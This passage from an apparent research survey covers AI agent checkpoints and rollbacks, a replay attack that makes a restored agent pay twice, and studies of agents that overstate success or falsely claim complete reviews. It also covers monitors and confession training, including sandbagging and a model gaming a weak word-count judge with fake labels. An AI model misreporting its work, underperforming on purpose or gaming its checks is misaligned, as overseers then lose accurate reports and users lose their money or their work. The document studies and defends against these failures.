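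The gap for shell commands is large because agents do much of their work through them. If Claude Code edits the schema file with its editing tool and then runs a script that rewrites 20 other files, a rewind restores the schema file but leaves the other 20 as the script wrote them. However, Anthropic explains that a rewind can also reverse a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had modified that file in the main conversation.

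Nous Research tries to close this gap in its Hermes agent, which also takes a checkpoint before destructive commands such as "rm" and "mv". The checkpoint would probably have helped the user in Vanlightly's example. But a list of command names can miss a deletion inside a script with a harmless name.

Claude Code usually doesn't restore edits made by helper agents either. It also skips files that are links to other locations, but it warns the user how many it skipped, and a debug log can list them. Cursor has no restore button for cloud agents because their changes happen outside the user's local workspace, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

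Restoring only the files or only the conversation can mislead the agent. If the user rewinds just the files, the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist, while rewinding just the conversation leaves changes in the files that the agent has no record of making. The second case resembles the SWE-Residual experiments, in which agents inherited unfinished work without its history and often accepted it as it was.

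### Outside services keep their changes

A local restore doesn't undo changes to remote services. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report of the corrections on the local disk. If the user restores the disk, the report disappears but the corrected records remain. Someone who then looks for the report could wrongly conclude that the agent had changed nothing.

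Restoring a checkpoint could also remove entries from the harness's durable list of resources. Suppose the harness keeps that list in the project folder and a checkpoint covers the whole folder. If the agent obtains key 17 after the checkpoint and the user then restores the checkpoint, the list will no longer include key 17, so the recovery program won't look for it. The harness should therefore keep the list somewhere that a restore can't change.

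Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimated how often a local restore would be enough. They had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge where each error began. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody restored and reran the failed runs to test these judgements.

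In one reported run, an agent couldn't find a colleague named Alex Turner in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would end the waiting but leave the account with the wrong name.

### Charged twice after a restore

A restored agent can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. Payment services guard against this by storing the result of each payment with a unique identifier supplied by the caller. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result and moves no money. This makes the request idempotent, as long as the caller reuses the identifier.

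Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how an agent can break that condition. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a random identifier, say 7f3a, and the bank sends Bob $500.
3. The agent requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
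4. The harness restores the checkpoint. The agent's context now contains neither the transfer nor 7f3a.
5. The agent generates a new identifier, say c91e, and sends the request again. The bank has no record of c91e, so it sends another $500.

The user has paid $1,000, and the bank's records show two separate payments that both look normal. Bob can repeat the trick after each restore.

An ordinary program can keep the same identifier when it repeats a request by saving the identifier before sending the request or by calculating it from fixed data. A restored agent writes the request again, so a random identifier will almost certainly change, and the wording may change too. Even when developers set a model to choose its most likely output every time, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. Calculating the identifier from the text therefore doesn't solve the problem.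 For example, "Invoice 204" and "Payment for invoice 204" would produce two identifiers for the same debt.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated identifiers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. This difference is unsurprising, because an agent that never returns to an earlier point has little reason to pay again. The bank's check didn't prevent the second payments, but the test can't be used to estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use, because every restore came at the worst possible moment.

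Their survey found that none of 12 agent frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Restores are one cause of this problem, but many of the bug reports they collected concern others, such as a tool that runs twice after the user approves it.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the same failure in LangGraph. After a return to a checkpoint saved once the user had approved an invoice, one approval can lead to two payments.

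A better identifier would come from the approval. If the harness labels the transfer "approval 91, payment 1" and stores that label outside the checkpoint, the restored agent's request will have the same label even if it is worded differently, so the bank can recognise the repeat. Each intended payment needs its own label, since the user might want to send Bob $500 twice. This approach fits a recommendation in *Always-On Agents* that every outside effect include a reference to the records that justified it.

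Gemini CLI stores the pending tool call with its checkpoint and offers the user the same call after a restore. Google uses this for file edits, but a harness could do the same for payments. If the stored call already included its identifier, the bank would recognise it as a repeat.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without sending the request. If something such as the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker.

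A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and directs it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service refused every reuse when it kept its own record of used tokens. The service has to keep this record because the restore erases the agent's record of having used the token.

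### Planarian: local copies and a log of remote changes

Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, combines a local checkpoint with compensating actions for remote changes. It runs the agent's local commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with its own files and processes. Calls to remote services go through a proxy, a program that can inspect and alter each request before passing it on. To save a "statepoint", Planarian does the following:

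1. It waits for unfinished tool calls to end and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the sandbox and saves its files and running processes.
3. It records how far the agent has got in its sequence of remote calls.
4. It unfreezes the sandbox.

A rollback stops the sandbox, reverses every remote call made since the statepoint, starting with the most recent, and then restores the files and processes. The remote service doesn't need a checkpoint feature of its own.

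The proxy prepares for this when each call goes out. Suppose the agent changes the delivery notes on 40 orders. The proxy copies the 40 rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one database transaction. To reverse the change, the proxy writes the old rows back. If the agent had added rows, the proxy would delete them. Because it takes the old values from the database, the proxy doesn't have to guess which tool undoes which, unlike RAC, but Guo and colleagues have built this only for SQL, the standard language for databases.

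Planarian keeps the conversation intact after a rollback and adds a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and a summary of what went wrong on earlier attempts. The agent can therefore avoid repeating a failed approach and, unlike in the payment example, its context still includes a record of earlier actions.

Guo and colleagues tested both whether rollback helps agents and how much time it costs.

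| Test | Result with Planarian | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mario, 100 steps | 15 times the score | No saved states |
| Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, 100 steps | 1.4 times the score in each | No saved states |
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% more time | 20% more with full copies |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% more time | 59% more with full copies |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% more time | No saved states |

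In the games, the agent could return to a point before its character died and try something else. Some of the gain didn't come from going back, because a version that saved states but couldn't return to them also scored higher than the version without saved states. Guo and colleagues included this version because saving a state can alter a game's timing. A character's death is also easier to notice than a wrong entry in a database.

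For the other tests, the researchers recorded a model's tool calls and replayed them, so each system did the same work. Planarian is fast because it copies only what has changed since the last statepoint, and does much of this while the agent is waiting for the model. This makes it practical to save a state after every tool call. But the replays don't test whether an agent would notice its mistake or pick the right statepoint.

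Like STRATUS, Planarian blocks any remote request it can't reverse. A request for a temporary cloud key would fail in the current version because the proxy has no compensating action for it. The agent might still get a key by running a command inside the sandbox, if the sandbox has network access. That request wouldn't go through the proxy, so a rollback would leave the key active.

### Later work that a restore erases

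Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, but in the online shop, customers and staff change it all day. Suppose the agent wrongly changes the address on an order at 10:00, the customer corrects it at 10:10 and the developer starts a rollback at 10:20. Planarian would restore the address from before 10:00 and erase the customer's correction. Its record identifies the affected row but doesn't include the value the agent wrote, so it can't detect that someone has changed the row since. If it stored that value, it could compare it with the current one and refer the conflict to a person when they differ.

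Restoring a whole database is riskier. If the last copy is from 9:00 and the developer restores it at noon, the shop loses three hours of orders, including those the agent never touched. PocketOS's customers lost newer records this way after the company restored a three-month-old copy. It is safer to restore the old copy to a separate database and use it to replace only the damaged rows.

Coding-agent checkpoints involve a similar trade-off. Gemini CLI returns every project file to its saved state, which can reverse a shell command's changes but also removes any edits the developer has made since. Claude Code leaves most files the agent didn't change alone, but it can still remove a developer's later edits to a file that the agent also changed. Hermes keeps the developer's edits by default and has a separate option for a full restore.

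A way to undo the restore would limit the damage. Replit lets users roll forward to a later checkpoint, but once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become part of a separate branch of the history. Rolling forward may not recover work that nobody saved in a checkpoint. A Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* that a restore couldn't be undone, but was told that the feature worked correctly. The harness can avoid relying on such features by saving the current state just before it restores an older one.

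Replit also advises users to tell their collaborators about a rollback. Otherwise a colleague may keep working from a file or a database column that no longer exists. This duty applies even if the restore works perfectly. It falls to whoever started the restore, because the agent's context may no longer contain the removed work.

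## Whether agents' final reports match what they did

At the end of a run, the agent usually reports what it did and what resulted. This work report may be all the user reads, and a later agent may rely on it too. If the agent in the schema example reports that the column is in place and everything is tidy, the developer has no reason to look for the key. Similarly, the Replit agent's false statement gave Lemkin no reason to try the rollback.

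Reporting is a separate duty from doing the work. An agent can fail to add the column and still report truthfully that the column is missing and key 17 is active, or it can add the column and report falsely, for example by describing tests it never ran.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compare each claim in a report with the agent's records on three points. For the claim "the new column works", they would be:

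1. Scope: if the agent tested only the order form, its records don't support a claim about the whole shop.
2. Conditions: a test on an empty database doesn't establish that the column works with live orders.
3. State: a test of the staged schema doesn't show that the live database has the column.

The researchers label a claim faithful if the records support it on all three points. They label it unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicts it or if it identifiably goes beyond what the records establish. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful, and a claim stays unresolved if the evidence is unavailable. An unfaithful claim can still be true if the agent had no grounds for it but happened to be right. Labeling a claim unfaithful also doesn't imply that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

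### A database fix that created no tables

One case in the study began with a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing:

1. The user reported the errors and asked the agent to repair the database setup.
2. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables. It reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them.
3. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.
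4. When the user challenged the claim, the agent re-examined the routine. It discarded any chunk of SQL that began with a comment, and every chunk began with one, so it created no tables.

A log would confirm that the agent had edited the code, but the edit shows only that the program now calls the routine. To claim that the tables exist, the agent needed further evidence, such as a list of the tables after a restart. It could have reported, just as briefly, that it had added the calls but not yet confirmed that they created the tables. The user would then have known what to check.

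### Unfaithful claims in real developer sessions

The case comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One researcher labelled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another checked the labels.

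At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A report counts even if its only error is a wrong number among a dozen accurate statements, so some of these reports may still be mostly accurate.

Yang and colleagues don't present this share as a rate for coding agents in general. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions and publish the logs with public code, and sessions whose work they abandoned may be missing. The true share within the sample could also be higher, because unresolved claims don't count as unfaithful.

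The researchers studied the kinds of claims using a separate set of 339. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised complete results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
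| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Overstated success takes three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent reported that something was complete although a part was missing. In 71, it said the code would work under a condthat the code didn't handle. In 56, including the database fix, it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. Much of the work behind these claims was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the request it was supposed to update still showed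 conflicts.

This category may be so large for at least two reasons. Most reports have to state whether the task succeeded, which gives agents many chances to overstate their success. Users also notice a feature that still doesn't work more easily than a result that the agent attributed to the wrong version. Since users had challenged every claim in this set, the second reason probably raises the 69.3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may affect the shares, and they don't break down the 162 reports by category. They also cite a suggestion that training rewards completion more than accurate reporting, but their data can't be used to test it.

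Relying on users to notice misreported actions is risky. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of agent failure, including misreported actions. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

After a user challenged a claim in SWE-chat, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so some long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

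These figures are a poor measure of the harm from a false report. They include the time agents spent finishing work they had wrongly reported as done, which they would have had to finish after a truthful report too. But they leave out the time users spent testing and reading between messages, and any harm from claims that nobody challenged.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Real sessions differ in task, model and records, so they are poorly suited to comparing models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a controlled experiment called OverclaimBench. In each of five scenarios, an agent receives a collection of files and has to write a one-page review:

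- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)

The agent is instructed to report how it scoped its review. The files in each scenario fit into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so agents using those models could have read all of them.

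After each run, a script searches the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. If any of a file's unique lines reached the agent or a helper agent, the file counts as touched. If any file is untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's report and the list of untouched files. The judge classifies the report by whether it discloses the gap, omits it or explicitly claims a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading in the last two cases.

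This test is lenient because it counts a file as read if the agent read even one line of it. Among the runs that read at least one line of every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. If the agent in such a run claimed to have read everything in full, that would not count as an overclaim.

Each model had 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open-weight models (the last four rows) ran in Claude Code.

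| Model | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap left out | Complete review claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
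| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

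Omissions can mislead as badly as false statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the agent's context. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only eight runs, so a count of false statements would make it look unusually accurate. When omissions are also counted, its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading about as often as Claude Fable 5's.

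By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review. It hadn't finished the task, but the user could see what was left to check.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it touched every file. It missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where it admitted a gap, partly because many of those were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to detect. Agents that admitted a gap therefore didn't review the files better, but they did give the user a reason to look further.

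To check the judge's labels, the researchers repeated each judgement eight times, and the judge gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the combined misleading rate. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, 13 of 15 provisional flags for overclaiming held up on a closer reading.

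The scenarios are a larger limitation. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made them large and demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent that changes one file may report on it much more accurately.

### Do instructions change the rate?

Smyth and colleagues varied only one instruction, the one about delegation. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they told half of the agents to use helper agents and the other half to do all the work themselves.

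| | Helpers prohibited | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents with helpers covered more files, so fewer reviews were misleading overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to find out. This may be because the main agent doesn't know what its helpers skipped, though the experiment didn't test this.

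OverclaimBench has no version with an explicit instruction to be honest. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues substantially increased disclosure in most of their eight scenarios by adding "Be honest in your response".

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tested a longer instruction that told agents to report anything they couldn't verify and to disclose any substitute sources. The agents couldn't complete their tasks as requested. For example, some had to summarise a file that the tools couldn't read. Compared with a neutral prompt, the instruction reduced unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 37.7% for Gemma3-12B. These are small models, and the result may not carry over to the ones in OverclaimBench. Still, an honesty instruction takes almost no effort to add, and on this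 evidence it helps but leaves many false reports.

Training has not removed the problem either. Smyth and colleagues note that the three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

### A key that the report doesn't mention

Neither study measures whether agents disclose the side effects they leave behind. Yang and colleagues check the claims an agent makes, so if a report accurately describes the new column but never mentions key 17, every claim in it can still be faithful. OverclaimBench does count omissions, but only of unread files. Its tasks are reviews that don't require the agent to set up temporary access.

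*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents left behind unrequested test and drafting scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often the agents mentioned the scripts to the user.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study that has yet to report results, contains a measure that would fit. It concerns external software libraries that an agent adds to a project, and asks what share of them the agent names in its reply:

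coverage = |disclosed ∩ used| / |used|

Coverage is the number of libraries the agent both used and disclosed, divided by the number it used. For cleanup, the same measure could count the things the agent created that are still present. If the agent leaves a key, a tunnel and a staged change but mentions only the staged change, its coverage is one third. The list of what is still present has to come from the harness and the services, because an agent that forgets the key in its report may also leave it off its own list.

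Rocchia's experiment is closer to a case of unfinished duty. In the agent's log, a tool accepts a query but never returns the results, and the user then asks a question that only those results could answer. A truthful reply would mention that the query is still pending. Rocchia tested whether agents disclose more when they also fill in a structured record with a section for open items. The record mirrored the prose, as the study's title states. A form with a field for "keys still active" would probably have the same weakness if the agent filled it in without checking the provider.

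### Three ways of checking a report

A developer can have another model compare the agent's report with the log, as FaithDetector (Yang and colleagues) does. The developer can also monitor the agent's internal states, as MCAIR (Xu and colleagues) does, or have the harness write the factual part of the report.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | Compares each claim with the log | The report, the log from before it, and a strong model to read both |
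| MCAIR | Estimates from the model's internal states whether its report will overstate success | Access to those states, and labelled runs from the same model |
| Report written by the harness | Lists recorded actions and what still exists | A complete log, a list of created resources, and access to the services that hold them |

#### Comparing claims with the log

FaithDetector runs on GPT-6 Astra. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, looks for evidence in the log and judges each claim, giving reasons. The four categories of unfaithful claim guide what it looks for. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

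| Result for unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 | 88.91% | 67.92% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). FaithDetector's headline score of 93.06% is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 for unfaithful claims and its F1 for faithful claims. Its F1 for faithful claims alone was 97.21%. The simple question scored 80.42% on macro-F1. Recall on unfaithful claims is more informative for someone who wants to catch false claims, and FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims.

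FaithDetector caught an agent that reported "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file existed. Such strictness would be useful when an agent reports revoking a temporary key, since the revocation command can fail. But FaithDetector can't flag a key that the agent never mentions, unless the agent makes a broader claim such as "everything is cleaned up".

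Checking whether an agent's final report matches what it did requires both the report and the log of its actions. In the pilot study for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model had to repair code whose tests contradicted each other. In 9 of 12 runs under one set of instructions, the agent edited the contradictory test, which would suggest a false claim of success if only the log were read. The agent had openly reported the edit in all nine runs.

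#### Monitoring the model's internal states

MCAIR doesn't compare the report with the log. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text:

1. At each step of the run, MCAIR records the hidden state at the end of the model's input.
2. It joins the state from the first step, a weighted average of the last two or three steps, and the state from the current step into one long list, z.
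3. It calculates a risk between 0 and 1 as σ(w·z + b). The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled runs, and σ converts the result to the 0–1 range.
4. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness instructs the agent to review its evidence and correct its course. MCAIR repeats the check on the final report before the user receives it.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three small open models, using 3,210 runs in total. The detectors reached F1 scores between 0.786 and 0.801, while the best judge models scored between 0.702 and 0.766. These scores can't be compared with FaithDetector's, because MCAIR evaluates whole runs on different tasks. The judge models were also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

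The corrections had a larger effect than the honesty instruction. With the neutral prompt, MCAIR reduced unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Adding the honesty instruction lowered the rates further, to 9.8% and 14.0%.

Part of MCAIR's score may come from detecting impossible tasks rather than unfaithful reports. All 940 unfaithful runs came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful runs came from solvable ones. A rule that flagged every run on an impossible task would have an F1 of about 0.69 on the whole dataset.

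The detectors also transferred poorly to some new tasks. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the detector for Qwen3-8B ranked web research runs no better than chance. A small number of labelled web runs fixed most of this problem. To use MCAIR for cleanup, a developer would therefore probably need labelled runs with both true and false agent reports about keys and processes.

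MCAIR can raise an alarm before the agent writes its report, and each risk calculation takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. But it doesn't identify which claim is false. Developers who use a closed model through its maker's service normally can't see the hidden states that such a detector needs, so only the maker could run one.

#### Letting the harness write the facts

A harness can prevent some false claims by filling in the facts itself. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a harness that uses a script to compute every reported count, so the model can't miscount. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) keeps the agent's claims but links each one to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole log.

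For the schema change, the harness could attach a list like this to the agent's report:

| Item | Status at 10:12 | Where the harness got it |
|---|---|---|
| Key 17 | Active | The cloud provider's list of keys |
| Tunnel | Running | The operating system's list of processes |
| New column | Staged, not applied | The database |
| Tests | Passed on the staged schema, not run on the live one | The harness's log |

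The key appears on this list whether or not the agent remembers it, provided the harness recorded it or can find it at the provider. A log of the agent's messages and tool calls may not be enough. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never send a command the agent requested, or may return only part of its output. The system described there therefore records what the harness did as well as what the agent asked for.

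The agent still has to explain in writing why it chose a particular design, because a list of facts can't show that. A detector such as FaithDetector can check the explanation against the log. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success include the version it applies to, the test conditions and anything still unverified.

A list of accurate facts can also mislead if it covers only what the agent did, as the statement about compiling 221 modules shows. For a review, the harness could run the kind of script OverclaimBench uses and print the names of files the agent never opened.

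## Training a model to report its own breaches: OpenAI's confessions

A harness can list the keys and processes that still exist, but only the agent can report that it guessed the new column's format because it never found the specification. Its ordinary work report may leave this out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early trial of a method that trains a model to admit such things in a second output, called a confession.

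### From the answer to the confession

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge is usually another model. For a confession, the steps are:

1. The model gives its main answer as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer's software and not from the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
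3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession. Admitting a breach doesn't lower the score of the main answer.

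In the schema example, a good confession would state that the column is in place, that the agent never revoked key 17, and that it wasn't sure whether the developer still needed the tunnel.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but training rewarded only the confession.

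### Why separate rewards should favour admission

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. In their example of a hard programming task, an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating earns more.

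The model then has to write a confession. Suppose a false denial also fools its judge half the time, while the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time. (The 90% is only for illustration.) If each accepted output earns one point, the expected totals after cheating are:

| Confession | Separate rewards | An admission forfeits the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deny cheating | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
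| Admit cheating | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

With separate rewards, admission earns more. If admitting the cheat costs the model its first reward, denial does.

Even with separate rewards, denial would earn more than admission if the judge accepted only 40% of honest admissions. The method therefore assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying convincingly. Barak and colleagues argue that a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, such as the line of code that tricks the tests, and that a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. This argument is weaker for mistakes, because a model that didn't notice its error has no evidence to offer.

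### Admissions, misses and false confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to get it to cheat, break instructions, scheme or hallucinate (present invented information as fact). *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed to at least half of its breaches. The average confession rate was 74.3%, according to Particle News' *openai tests confession channel to get ai models to admit misbehavior*.

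OpenAI's headline figure is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, the share of all runs in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. Because the total includes runs with nothing to confess, the figure understates how often the model fails to confess a breach. If a model breaks an instruction in 20 of 100 runs and confesses in 15 of those, the rate is 5%, even though it failed to confess a quarter of its breaches.

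Five of the evaluations tested hallucination.

| | Confessed to hallucinating | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares add up to only 95.3%, so any rate calculated from them is approximate. The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. A false confession about cleanup would often be quick to check, because the harness can query the provider to see whether key 17 still works. A false confession about whether the agent followed a vague instruction would take a person longer to check.

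Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the behaviour broke an instruction and less likely to be unsure whether the behaviour had happened. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved.

Results got worse on one test, for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The model was given information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. An agent could similarly admit that a key is still active without saying that it kept the key for later use.

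### A judge that couldn't count words

The researchers also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge for both outputs. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual length, and the judge often accepted the labels.

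As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they improved during training until the model admitted nearly all its wrong word counts. In the chef's letter, the model confessed that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

This fits the argument about incentives well. Even a judge that can't count reliably can check a wrong count once the confession points it out. But the experiment didn't include a comparison where the model learned the same trick without confession training, so the improvement could partly have come from the main training.

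### Marks's doubts and OpenAI's replies

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has also trained models to report on themselves, questions whether the method made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when simply asked to. Neither the training tasks nor the evaluations clearly gave it a reason to lie in a confession, so there may have been little dishonesty for the training to remove.

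Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, gave evidence for this. The team had examined the model's missed confessions from before and after training and found no deliberate omissions in either set. Boaz Barak also agreed that the evaluations were designed to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, not dishonest confessions.

Marks first suspected that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences. Wu replied that the evaluations used a different prompt, which asked whether the confession described a particular behaviour, such as answering questions incorrectly. Marks then suggested instead that the model had become more thorough. Wu thought this might be right but didn't rule out an improvement in honesty. He also acknowledged that the training judge seemed to prefer longer confessions, and that false confessions had risen slightly on some evaluations. A model that mentions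 more possible faults would write longer confessions and make more false ones.

They also disagreed about what the word-count experiment would have shown without confession training, a comparison none of them had run. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate, and Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat. Marks thought it might rise anyway, because in unpublished experiments from a similar setting he hadn't seen models become more secretive as they learned to cheat.

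The dispute matters less to someone looking for forgotten keys than to someone worried about deception, because a more thorough list of the agent's obligations would help find the keys even if the model was never inclined to lie.

Other training experiments had broadly similar results. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Models trained this way also revealed hidden objectives under questioning in nearly every test, while models without the training almost never did. But the training included the wrong first answers as well as the honest replies. Marks reports an unpublished test in which training only on the honest second replies had almost no effect, presumably because the model already gave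 them before training.

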